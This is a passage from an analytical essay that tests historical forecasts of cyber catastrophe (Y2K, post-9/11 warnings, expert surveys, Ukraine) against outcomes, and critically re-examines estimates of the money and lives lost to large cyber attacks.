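Officials in English-speaking countries had shifted their concern to Y2K failures abroad. In September 1999 the Senate committee was particularly concerned about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, and thought the effects might include a mild downturn in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. A British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center disagreed, forecasting many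 errors but only a limited effect on essential services. An analyst quoted by Computerworld found it "ridiculous" that Italy and Spain, seriously behind six months earlier, could suddenly be ready.

### What happened, and what it cost

Hundreds of things went wrong, and people fixed most of them quickly. The Senate committee lists late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, problems with 911 service in several places, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. The committee expected the full extent of the problems to remain unknown, because neither companies nor countries had any reason to report their own mistakes. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

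The worst documented harm from the millennium bug came from software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. It produced 150 incorrect results in prenatal screening for Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed for four months. According to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, the hospital had told women at high risk that their risk was low. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others decided late to have abortions.

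Nobody knows what the preparations cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business had spent about $100 billion, and the consultancy Gartner said $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion, for the private sector alone, to $500 billion, from a Newsweek journalist. The market research company IDC put the worldwide total at $320 billion. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that IDC later blamed hype for $70 billion of overspending, which would be a little over a fifth of that total.

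### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Y2K is the standard example of the prevention paradox, where a successful warning looks like a false alarm. The idea is sound, but it can excuse any failed prediction unless it can be tested. It can be tested for Y2K, because if the repairs prevented a disaster, places that made few repairs should have suffered unless something else protected them.

Italy made few preparations for Y2K. Its official committee first met in February 1999, and that year the committee's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of eastern Europe did almost nothing. The economist John Quiggin, who had argued before the event that Y2K was overblown, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that these countries fared about as well as the ones that had spent heavily. So did small businesses and schools that had not prepared. He concludes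 that most of the money was wasted, and that for all but a few critical systems the sensible policy was "fix on failure", which means repairing things only after they break.

The usual reply is that Italy and Bulgaria depended less on computers. The chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission made this argument when he rejected IDC's figure for overspending, and it is somewhat persuasive for poor countries. Quiggin thinks it is absurd for Italy, and argues that countries with older machines should have had more trouble, because the habit of storing years as two digits came from the 1960s and 1970s.

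The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) has a better reply, which is that countries that started late could make repairs faster and more cheaply. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few cents because programmers wrote tools that automated most of the work. By 1999 engineers also knew which equipment was likely to be faulty, so latecomers could skip years of fruitless checking. Italy could therefore do in months what had taken Americans years. The Senate committee adds that many countries turned their computers' clocks back, or put extra staff on duty and ran equipment by hand.

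This probably explains much of the gap in spending, but not all of it. The centre adjusted the spending of 50 countries for the number of automated systems in each, and got figures from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. It said this was partly because countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more. But the adjustment should already have removed much of that difference, and Sweden's figure is still about 160 times Bulgaria's. Quiggin also asks why Australia should not have waited and copied too, if the latecomers did so well by copying. A fair answer is that somebody had to go first and find the faults. That is a better justification for the early testing than for the spending of late 1999, when many of the test results were reassuring.

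Quiggin's 1999 argument is slightly too strong. Gartner had said that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so doubling that count gave Quiggin a best estimate of zero for 2000. But a count of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the expected number of failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and five or six in 2000 would have been no surprise, though that would have been far from the collapse of society.

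The repairs did prevent failures. Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to the last day of 1999, and the security system would not let anybody in or out. Thomas's (2017) lecture slides list Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system among the equipment that failed in tests. Some large scanners at Cambridge would have failed without new software. "Fix on failure" works only if somebody notices the failure, and a plausible wrong number can go unnoticed for months, as in Sheffield.

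The prevention paradox applies to individual systems, especially large financial ones, where repairs prevented failures. It doesn't explain why the predicted general collapse never happened. That prediction assumed a failure rate for embedded chips that was thousands of times too high, and repairing some chips couldn't have changed how often the others failed.

The Cooperation Center, which believed in the repairs, and Quiggin, who didn't, had made nearly the same forecast, so the quiet new year can't show which was right about the repairs. Each side has still treated it as proof. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin reports that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that there was almost no serious research on the costs and benefits. A software engineer who had worked on pathology laboratories replied that his team had found faults that could have delayed urgent tests for many patients.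 Quiggin accepted that the work had been a success for programmers with critical systems, but complained that small businesses had paid for it too.

He also explains why so few people argued for waiting. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the money saved and a lot of blame if anything broke. A manager who recommended a full programme of repairs was safe, because a January without failures would look like success. Officials deciding whether to warn of a cyber attack have faced similar incentives.

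### A forecast made eleven days after 9/11

On 22 September 2001 a Dartmouth College institute published *Cyber Attacks During the War on Terrorism* (Vatis, 2001), a forecast of the computer attacks that would follow America's retaliation for 9/11. Vatis, the institute's director, had previously run the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure. He saw a "strong possibility" of attacks by terrorists, their sympathisers, hostile states and thrill-seekers. They would probably deface websites, flood them with junk traffic and break into networks, "potentially resulting in critical infrastructure outages".

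The evidence came from four recent conflicts. Pro-Pakistan hackers, for example, defaced 45 Indian websites in 1999 and 275 in the first eight months of 2001. Chinese hackers hit about 1,200 American sites after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. Junk traffic periodically stopped NATO's servers during the Kosovo war. These cases support a forecast of more defaced websites, but hackers did not cut off the power in any of them.

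Ten years later Jason Healey checked Vatis's forecast group by group for the Atlantic Council. He found no notable cyberterrorism and no noteworthy retaliation by states. Vatis had correctly said that sympathisers were more likely to attack than terrorists were, but Healey called their attacks "entirely forgettable". Spying and crime had dominated the decade. Healey still judged the predictions well reasoned. That is generous, since the forecast described its worst outcome with words like "possible" and "potentially", and almost nothing could have proved that part wrong. Three months before Vatis, Lawrence Gershwin had told Congress more plainly that governments would remain a greater threat than terrorists, and this came true.

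The most precise technical warning in the Dartmouth paper proved accurate. The paper cited other researchers' prediction that new worms might spread in minutes, too fast for anyone to react. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which had nothing to do with terrorism, infected most of the machines vulnerable to it in about ten minutes.

### Surveys of experts

In 2014 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked whether, by 2025, "a major cyber attack [will] have caused widespread harm to a nation's security" and to its capacity to defend itself and its people. The question defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or damage or theft in the tens of billions of dollars. Pew's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014) reports that 61 per cent of the 1,642 respondents said yes. This is one of the few expert forecasts with both a date and a threshold.

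On the plainest reading, the majority's prediction was wrong. No cyber attack had killed large numbers of people by the predicted date. NotPetya, the destructive Russian attack of 2017, is usually estimated to have caused about $10 billion in damage, just below the question's money threshold. Few people would say that it reduced any country's capacity to defend itself, except perhaps Ukraine's for a short time. The question was about a single major attack, so the combined losses from years of stolen trade secrets would not count.

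The 61 per cent is also a less clear forecast than it looks. It is the share of respondents who said yes, not a 61 per cent probability, and Pew invited experts to take part rather than drawing a random sample. Some who said yes thought major attacks had already happened, citing Stuxnet. One chief executive counted as a yes wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that the risks would be there. Jeremy Epstein, the security specialist who had answered Brito and Watkins three years earlier, expected billions of dollars of damage to build up so slowly that people would accept it as a cost of doing business. His forecast was closer to what happened than a simple yes or no. Among those who said no, some expected security to improve steadily, some thought the threat of retaliation would hold states back, and others noted that thieves who find a useful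 weakness have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Black Hat, a large security conference, asked its attendees a much easier question, whether they expected a successful attack on American critical infrastructure within two years. In *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017), 60 per cent expected one, 30 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent disagreed. In *Where Cybersecurity Stands* (2018), 69 per cent expected one, and only 15 per cent thought that government and industry were prepared. Inside Cybersecurity reports that by 2019, 77 per cent of a sample of more than 300 expected a major breach within two years.

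The 2019 group was right. In May 2021 criminals scrambled the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. Whether the earlier forecasts were right depends on what "successful" means. In March 2018 the US government said that Russian hackers had got into the networks of energy companies, so they had succeeded in breaking in, but the power stayed on. The share reached 77 per cent in the same summer that the first two-year window closed, so two years without a major disruption had not made these experts any less worried. They may have been watching the intrusions, or may not have known that a deadline had passed.

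In January 2023 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which 93 per cent of security leaders and 86 per cent of business leaders thought it at least moderately likely that political instability would lead to a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" within two years. No such event had happened by the end of that period. The closest was in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The effects were far-reaching, but the cause was an accident unrelated to politics, and most of the affected companies recovered within days. The survey did not define "catastrophic", and a "moderately likely" event may still not happen. Even so, these leaders' next forecast of the same kind deserves less weight because the event they thought likely did not occur.

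### The war in Ukraine

Russian hackers had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, so before the invasion of February 2022 many analysts reasonably expected computer attacks to play a large part in it. In January 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Russia would consider attacking American networks if it thought the Western response threatened its long-term security. That warning is hard to test because nobody outside Moscow can check what Russia considered. Two scholars, Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, made a more testable prediction in War on the Rocks about two weeks before the invasion. They argued that there would be no cyber "shock and awe" and that computer attacks would add little to Russian military power.

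Russian hackers did attack Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion began, they sent commands through the satellite company Viasat's network that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of modems. Ukrainian users lost their connections, and a German company lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines. Hackers also used several kinds of data-wiping software against Ukrainian government offices and companies. In April 2022 a Russian military unit known as Sandworm tried to black out part of the country by attacking substations. Ukrainian specialists and the Slovak company ESET stopped the attack, and a Ukrainian official said that about two million people would otherwise have lost power.

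One reading is that Ukraine's cyber defence worked. Microsoft argued in June 2022 that early warning and automatic updates had blunted most of the attacks, and that Ukraine had protected its records by moving them to servers abroad. Microsoft sells such services, but it had also seen many of the attacks on its customers' machines. The other reading is that cyber operations mattered little compared with artillery and missiles. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, came close to this view in a study that December.

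As with Y2K, the useful cases are those where the protection failed. The Viasat attack worked as intended, at the best possible moment for Russia, and Russian forces still failed to take Kyiv. In October 2022 Sandworm caused a blackout, according to the security company Mandiant, but missile strikes at the same time did far more damage to the power system. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of machines at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile phone company. About 24 million customers lost service, some for days, but the front line didn't move. Defence clearly stopped some attacks, but the ones that got through changed so little that the second reading explains more. Russia may have held back its best tools, though it is hard to see why.

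### What the forecasters left out

In 2018 researchers at Berkeley wrote four scenarios for computer security in 2025. Two of the researchers, Merrill and Weber (2025), reviewed the results in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*. They think they were right that technology would advance in jumps and that governments would treat computer chips and AI as national assets. They missed the growth of ransomware, which they call "an ironic and unacceptable miss". Ransomware grew because skilled programmers began renting their software to criminals who could not have written it, while the technology itself changed much less. The scenarios also missed attacks through suppliers, such as the SolarWinds operation.

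Their review is unusually candid, but its list of mistakes omits two events that the scenarios assumed and that never happened. One of the four scenarios began after "catastrophic security failures", and another began after insecurity had nearly brought down the internet economy. They say that scenarios are meant to help people prepare and are not precise predictions, which is fair, but a reader in 2018 would have expected a disaster but not ransomware.

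The Dartmouth forecast had a similar gap. It mentioned organised crime and spying but was mainly about enemies who wanted to hurt the United States, while thieves and spies carried out most of the attacks in the following decade. People who imagine an attack seem to start with the damage and then look for somebody who would want to cause it, so they can overlook criminals, who start with what somebody will pay for.

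### The predictions side by side

| Forecast | Deadline | What it foresaw | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 1998 | Early 2000 | 80% chance of some disruption in Britain | Nothing measurable | Undecidable |
| Senate committee, 1999 | Early 2000 | Breakdowns abroad, perhaps a mild US downturn | Minor faults | Failed |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center, 1999 | Early 2000 | Few if any serious disruptions | Minor faults | Fulfilled |
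| Quiggin, 1999 | Early 2000 | Little trouble even for the unprepared | Minor faults | Fulfilled |
| Gershwin, 2001 | 2006 to 2011 | Governments a greater threat than terrorists | Spying by states, no notable cyberterrorism | Fulfilled |
| Vatis, 2001 | None fixed | Attacks on websites, possible outages | Forgettable attacks, no outages | Undecidable |
| Pew Research Center, 2014 (61%) | 2025 | Many deaths or tens of billions of dollars in harm | No single attack on that scale | Failed |
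| Black Hat, 2017 (60%) | July 2019 | "Successful" attack on US infrastructure | Intrusions without major disruption | Undecidable |
| Black Hat, 2018 (69%) | June 2020 | The same | The same | Undecidable |
| Black Hat survey, 2019 (77%) | Summer 2021 | Major infrastructure breach | Colonial Pipeline | Fulfilled |
| Homeland Security, 2022 | None | Russia "would consider" attacking US networks | Unknown | Undecidable |
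| Maschmeyer and Kostyuk, 2022 | The war in Ukraine | Cyber attacks would add little | Many attacks, little military effect | Fulfilled |
| World Economic Forum, 2023 (93% and 86%) | January 2025 | "Catastrophic" event | None | Failed |

Two of these marks need explaining. The Senate committee wrote of what "could" happen abroad, but it conceded in its final report that there had been fewer problems than predicted. Anderson's forecast gave probabilities, so one result can't refute it.

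A success rate worked out from the table would be misleading, because four of the thirteen rows are about the same night and three come from the same conference. Predictions of disaster are also easier to find than predictions that little would happen, because newspapers report them at the time and sceptics collect them afterwards. Correct warnings tend to be forgotten. Willis Ware warned about intruders on shared networks in 1967, but such intrusions are now so ordinary that nobody lists his warning as a successful forecast. A fair test would gather every forecast made in some past year before looking at how any of them turned out, and nobody seems to have done that.

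This bias affects the table's value as evidence about forecasters more than its value as evidence about catastrophe. A different choice of predictions might make experts look much better or much worse, but no choice could have included a correct forecast of a cyber catastrophe, because there hadn't been one.

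## What cyber attacks have cost in money and lives

Computer attacks and failures that hit many victims at once cost about $356 billion between 1998 and 2024, according to the fullest available count. Natural disasters can cost nearly as much in a single year. The money figures are less reliable than they look. Deaths are harder to count, but the best estimate for American hospitals is a few dozen over six years. These losses are serious but far short of a cyber catastrophe.

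The money figures come from *Rewriting History* (2026), in which Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral student, gathered 93 published estimates from 20 sources for 24 events. He included only events that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He chose that threshold over $1 billion because it added two events to a short list. He calls the events catastrophes in the insurers' sense, meaning any loss that is spread widely enough. According to his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), the United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them minor.

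Johansmeyer used the available estimate when an event had only one, or several copies of the same one. When the estimates were close together, he took the average or the figure from the best source. When they were far apart, he used his judgement, and he is frank about how rough this was. The only source for the Chernobyl virus of 1998 gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He read "several billion" as $2 billion, the smallest number that fits the plural, and chose $1 billion because it was near the middle.

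The $356 billion is the sum, in 2025 dollars, of the 24 losses in his final table. Another table in the paper groups the events by how well their sources agree, and its totals add up to about $378 billion. He doesn't explain the difference. The final table is better to use because it lists every event separately.

In that table, 14 of the 24 events and 82 per cent of the losses date from 1998 to 2004. Johansmeyer concludes that attacks on this scale are affordable and have become rarer and smaller, but the first conclusion is much better supported than the second.

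### Two worms and a London consultancy

SoBig and MyDoom, two worms that spread by email in 2003 and 2004, account for $146 billion, or 41 per cent of the total. The estimates for both worms depend partly on mi2g, a London security consultancy. Estimates for SoBig fell into two groups, at about $30 billion and $37 billion before adjusting for inflation, and Johansmeyer chose the higher group because it included mi2g's estimate. For MyDoom, most sources gave $38 billion, and mi2g gave $38.5 billion.

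Agreement between sources means little if they copied each other. Johansmeyer had two damage estimates for a worm called Swen, $9.2 billion from mi2g and $10.4 billion from a 2020 blog post by the computer maker HP, which claimed to have its own method. But the $10.4 billion figure was also mi2g's. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, which Donelan posted to a mailing list for network engineers years before HP's post, lists it among the firm's estimates.

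On 28 August 2003, Redmond Channel Partner's *Sobig Damage Estimate Increased* (2003) reported that mi2g had raised its estimate of the SoBig worm's damage from $5.59 billion to $7.05 billion in under two days, while some other firms thought the worm was slowing down. Five days later, *Virus Damage Worst on Record for August* (Gaudin, 2003) reported that the estimate was $29.7 billion. That November, a U.S. House of Representatives hearing was told that the worm's main version had done over $500 million of damage, although some estimates ran into billions.

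Congress's research service compared mi2g's cost estimates with those of a rival firm, Computer Economics, in *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004). The two firms gave the same figure for the ILOVEYOU virus, $8.75 billion, and nearly the same figures for several other attacks. But mi2g put the cost of SoBig at $30.9 billion, while Computer Economics put it at $1.1 billion. For Klez, another email worm, their estimates were $14.9 billion and $0.75 billion. The firms may have defined the attacks differently, for example by counting several versions of a worm as one attack. Both sold security services and kept their models secret, so outsiders couldn't check their estimates.

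The number of computers MyDoom infected gives a rough check on estimates of its damage. iTnews' *MyDoom rings up $4 billion in damage* reports that Computer Economics put the damage at about $4 billion, and that the worm infected an estimated 500,000 computers. An estimate of $38.5 billion works out to $77,000 per infected computer. That total also covered delays for people whose computers were not infected, but it is hard to see how those delays could account for most of it.

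mi2g's defence of its damage estimate makes the estimate less credible. In a letter that The Register printed in *Counting the cost of cybergeddon*, the firm's chairman broke the damage down by country. He put Britain's losses at between $10.3 billion and $12.7 billion, nearly as much as those of the United States, and Germany's at less than $1 billion, although Germany had a larger economy than Britain and also used email widely. The figures probably reflect the damage mi2g heard about, since a British firm with mostly British contacts would hear about more damage in Britain.

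Critics had been attacking mi2g for years. Leyden (2002), in *Why is mi2G so unpopular?*, describes the firm's prediction in late 1999 that a virus would cause widespread losses by moving companies' clocks forward to 2000. The firm replied that its analysis rested on reliable research and experienced professionals. When the MyDoom figure came out, Rosenberger (2004), in *Absurd MyDoom damage values*, pointed out that it equalled 40 per cent of the cost of the damage to New York on 11 September 2001.

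Johansmeyer knows about these accusations and, oddly, suggests that they may be the best sign of mi2g's credibility. His better defence is that even exaggerated losses are small beside those from natural disasters, so correcting them would only strengthen his case. That is true of total losses, but it doesn't support his claim that losses have declined, because all the doubtful mi2g figures are from the early years.

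### How much of the decline is real

Removing SoBig and MyDoom altogether is too harsh, since both worms certainly cost money. A fairer test replaces mi2g's figures for SoBig, MyDoom and Klez with those of Computer Economics, using Johansmeyer's adjustment for inflation. The last row of the table also drops Swen, Mimail and Yaha, whose figures seem to have come only from mi2g, and uses the highest published estimates for two recent events.

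| Figures used | Total, 1998 to 2024 | Share from 1998 to 2004 | Yearly average, 1998 to 2004 | Yearly average, 2005 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's final table | $356bn | 82% | $42bn | $3.2bn |
| Without SoBig and MyDoom | $210bn | 70% | $21bn | $3.2bn |
| Computer Economics' figures for SoBig, MyDoom and Klez | $182bn | 65% | $17bn | $3.2bn |
| As above, without Swen, Mimail and Yaha, and with the highest estimates for MOVEit and CrowdStrike | $143bn | 43% | $9bn | $4.1bn |

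So losses in the early years were either thirteen times those of later years or about twice as high, depending on whom one believes.

Johansmeyer treated loss estimates for the two recent events more sceptically than those for the old ones. In 2023 criminals stole data from thousands of organisations through a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files. The published estimates, $9.9 billion to $15.8 billion, came from multiplying the number of stolen records by $165, IBM's figure for the average cost per record. Johansmeyer noticed that this method gave a small reinsurance company a loss of $198 million, nearly 80 per cent of its yearly premiums. He asked several insurers, who all thought the total was below $1 billion, and he used $1 billion. For the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, he chose an estimate of $1.7 billion over one of $5.4 billion, partly because of what insurers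 had paid.

These were sensible choices, but it is too late to ask insurers about the worms of 2003. Where the old estimates disagreed, he generally took a high one. For ILOVEYOU he used $15 billion, although mi2g and Computer Economics both estimated $8.75 billion. For Nimda he took the larger of two questionable figures. He also adjusted for inflation at about 3 per cent a year, somewhat faster than American prices actually rose, which makes the oldest losses look even bigger.

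Some decline probably happened, since 12 of the 22 events other than SoBig and MyDoom came in the first seven years, when far fewer people had computers. But we can't tell from the record exactly how steep it was. Johansmeyer's own interpretation has varied too. *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, an article he wrote after the CrowdStrike failure, described the events as smaller but seemingly more frequent.

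### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two best-known events on the list happened about six weeks apart in 2017. Both used a tool that the NSA had built to break into computers through a flaw in Windows. Unknown hackers had published the tool in April. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, but many owners hadn't installed it.

The WannaCry ransomware worm appeared on 12 May 2017. It scrambled the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded $300 to restore each machine, but the attackers collected only about $140,000. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The worm checked for a web address before it ran and stopped if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address to study the worm, which halted it on the first day. The American and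 British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

The standard estimate of the damage is $4 billion, or $5.2 billion in 2025 dollars. Johansmeyer found it in three places, all of which trace back to the modelling company Cyence. CBS News reported four days after the outbreak that losses could reach that amount, so the accepted total is an early projection that people kept repeating.

NotPetya did more damage. Sandworm, the Russian military unit, had hacked the company that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by many Ukrainian businesses, and on 27 June the hackers sent out malicious code as an update to the program. NotPetya used the NSA's tool, but it also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others, so it could spread to computers that had the patch. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had no way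 to unscramble the data. It reached at least 65 countries.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. According to Andy Greenberg in Wired, it lost every copy of the database that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. They refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but the New Jersey courts sided with Merck.

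The accepted estimate of NotPetya's cost, $10 billion at the time and $13 billion in 2025 dollars, comes from the White House. Greenberg listed the losses of six large companies, which add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest must be inferred losses at businesses that published nothing, and at customers and suppliers. Two RAND researchers estimated a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, and Johansmeyer excluded both ends as outliers. One of the figures he kept, $8 billion, came from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. The White House figure is plausible, but nobody has published the calculation behind it. If RAND's upper figure were right, the later years in the last row of the table would average about $7 billion, and most of the decline would disappear.

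In a summary of his paper *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, Johansmeyer puts the cost of attacks by states at $40 billion over 26 years. The costs of WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha add up to almost exactly that amount. Yaha, a worm that came out of a quarrel between Indian and Pakistani hackers, accounts for more than half, and its cost estimate seems to come from mi2g. Without Yaha, large multi-victim attacks by states cost about $18 billion, nearly all of it in two months of 2017.

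### What the list leaves out

Johansmeyer excluded attacks on a single victim, however expensive, because a loss to one company need not spread through the economy. His list leaves out the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, which he says cost $1.4 billion.

An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, which stopped production for about five weeks, shows the difficulty with this rule. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates such events, put the economic loss at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with only about £196 million in direct costs to the company, according to PrivacyEngine, a privacy software firm. The company reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million for one quarter, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, according to SecurityBrief UK. The centre counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers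 and dealers. British car production fell by more than a quarter that September, which helped shrink the whole economy that month.

At $2.5 billion, the attack would rank above nine of the 24 events on the list. One of those nine is the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments in the United States. There too, hackers broke into one company and the damage spread to others that relied on it. Johansmeyer's figure of $1.6 billion for that attack covers only the losses of the company's owner, UnitedHealth, not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that weren't paid. UnitedHealth later put its own cost for the year at about $3.1 billion.

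Other large losses of the past two years also fall outside the definition. Ransomware attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op in April 2025 cost between £270 million and £440 million, according to Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*. Thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. Theft transfers money rather than destroying it, so it harms the wider economy less than an idle factory does.

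The biggest omission is ordinary crime. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, much of it fraud. That is nearly four times the $4.3 billion Johansmeyer gives for his three events of that year.

Ordinary losses also seem to be growing. Verizon studied about 70,000 American insurance claims and found that the median cost of a breach rose 80 per cent, from $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon Business Study Finds Median Breach Costs Have Nearly Doubled Since 2019*. Consumer prices rose 23 per cent over the same period. The better-known figure from IBM (2026), $4.99 million, is about 45 times as high, but it is an average, which a few enormous losses pull up, and it comes from a survey of breached organisations rather than insurance records. In Britain, the share of businesses that lost revenue or share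 value after a breach or attack rose from 2 to 5 per cent in a year, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*.

So large events with many victims may have become less costly, while smaller losses became more costly. This fits Jeremy Epstein's 2014 forecast that damage would build up slowly.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre describes the attack on M&S and Co-op as "narrow and deep", because a few companies suffered badly. It describes CrowdStrike's failure as shallow and broad, because many companies suffered a little. A cyber catastrophe would have to be deep and broad. In June 2025, CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2* quoted the centre as saying that Britain had not yet seen such an event. The Jaguar Land Rover attack that summer rated only category 3 out of 5.

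### Deaths

For years people could say that no cyber attack had killed anyone. That is almost certainly no longer true, although the evidence is statistical.

*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay of the University of Minnesota, examines 74 ransomware attacks that hit 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Such attacks can cut doctors off from records, scans and drug-dispensing machines, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. Using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, the researchers compared patients who were in a hospital when it was attacked with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. People still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers also checked whether the same gap between the two groups appeared at other hospitals in the state.

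The death rate in the attacked hospitals rose by an extra 0.77 percentage points, a relative increase of about 21 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 per cent of the time. Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36 per cent. It was larger still in the 31 most disruptive attacks, as one would expect if the attacks were the cause. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), gives an increase of 34 to 38 per cent.

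*The State of Ransomware in the U.S.*, by the blogger Dissent (2024), repeats the team's estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in those six years. Applying the two increases to about 5,500 patients would give that range, so it seems to reflect the choice of comparison hospitals and not the full statistical uncertainty. That uncertainty would run from about zero to nearly 90 deaths for the lower estimate alone.

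The count could also be too high, because the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some of those who died may have had only weeks to live. It could be too low because it leaves out younger patients, everyone outside traditional Medicare, and every other country. A study of WannaCry's effect on English hospitals found no increase in deaths, perhaps because the disruption was short.

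Blaming an attack for a particular death is much harder. Risky Biz News' *Ransomware attacks increase hospital mortality rates* calls the attempt somewhat ridiculous, because ransomware kills the way a flood or an epidemic can, by delaying care that would have saved people. One death in London comes close to a confirmed case. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test was one of the contributing factors.

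These attackers were extorting money, and the deaths were an unintended side effect. Denning's division between capable hackers and murderous terrorists doesn't cover deaths caused this way.

### The blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. It was the first known blackout caused by a cyber attack. The hackers had got into three regional power companies months earlier through emails with infected attachments, then stolen passwords and learned how the controls worked. That afternoon, operators watched as the hackers moved their cursors and opened circuit breakers. The hackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices that passed commands to the substations, and jammed a call centre so that customers couldn't report the failure.

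Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies had to run parts of their networks manually for months.

The second attack, on 17 December 2016, was more sophisticated and even shorter. It hit one transmission substation north of Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for roughly an hour. This time the hackers had written software, now known as Industroyer, that could send commands directly to the breakers without anyone moving a cursor. It also had a tool to disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment before a surge can destroy it. In 2019 Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos argued that the hackers had hoped engineers would wreck the equipment by rushing to restore power while the relays were off. But the tool failed because of a programming mistake.

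If Slowik is right, the worst attack on a power grid so far was an attempt to cause lasting damage that failed because of a bug, so it was more dangerous than the one-hour outage suggests. Still, no attacker has come anywhere near the scale of the accidental 2003 blackout in North America, which affected about 50 million people.

### Storms, floods and imagined disasters

Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024, according to an estimate by the reinsurer Munich Re that Johansmeyer uses. Even in 2003, the worst year on his list, large cyber events with many victims cost about $132 billion by his generous figures. He had earlier calculated that WannaCry and NotPetya together cost roughly a fifth as much as Hurricane Ida did in 2021.

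In his January 2026 slides, Johansmeyer gives a much higher figure for the cost of the 2024 disasters, $635.8 billion, and doesn't explain where it comes from. He claims that a single year of disasters often costs more than all the cyber events since 1998, which is true of 2024 if his figure is right but narrowly false if Munich Re's is. Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, estimated $318 billion for that year, so the lower figure is probably right.

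The comparison understates the relative cost of cyber attacks because Munich Re counts disasters of all sizes, while Johansmeyer counts only cyber events above $800 million with many victims. Adding ordinary cybercrime would narrow the gap considerably. But the comparison shows that rich countries regularly absorb losses of this size without collapsing.

Insurers worry about bigger attacks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has commissioned several scenarios of extreme attacks, and the results of three of them vary widely.

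| Lloyd's scenario | Imagined event | Estimated economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Malware destroys 50 generators and blacks out the north-eastern United States | $243 billion to over $1 trillion |
| 2017 | Hackers bring down a major cloud computing provider | $53 billion on average in the extreme version, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion |
| 2023 | An attack disrupts payments around the world | $3.5 trillion over five years |

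In the 2015 scenario, 93 million people lost power, some for weeks. Five months after Lloyd's published it, the real attack in Ukraine cut power to 225,000 customers for a few hours. The $3.5 trillion loss in the 2023 scenario is about ten times the total of Johansmeyer's list. Spread over five years, it would be less than 1 per cent of the world's output, a severe loss but not an economic collapse.

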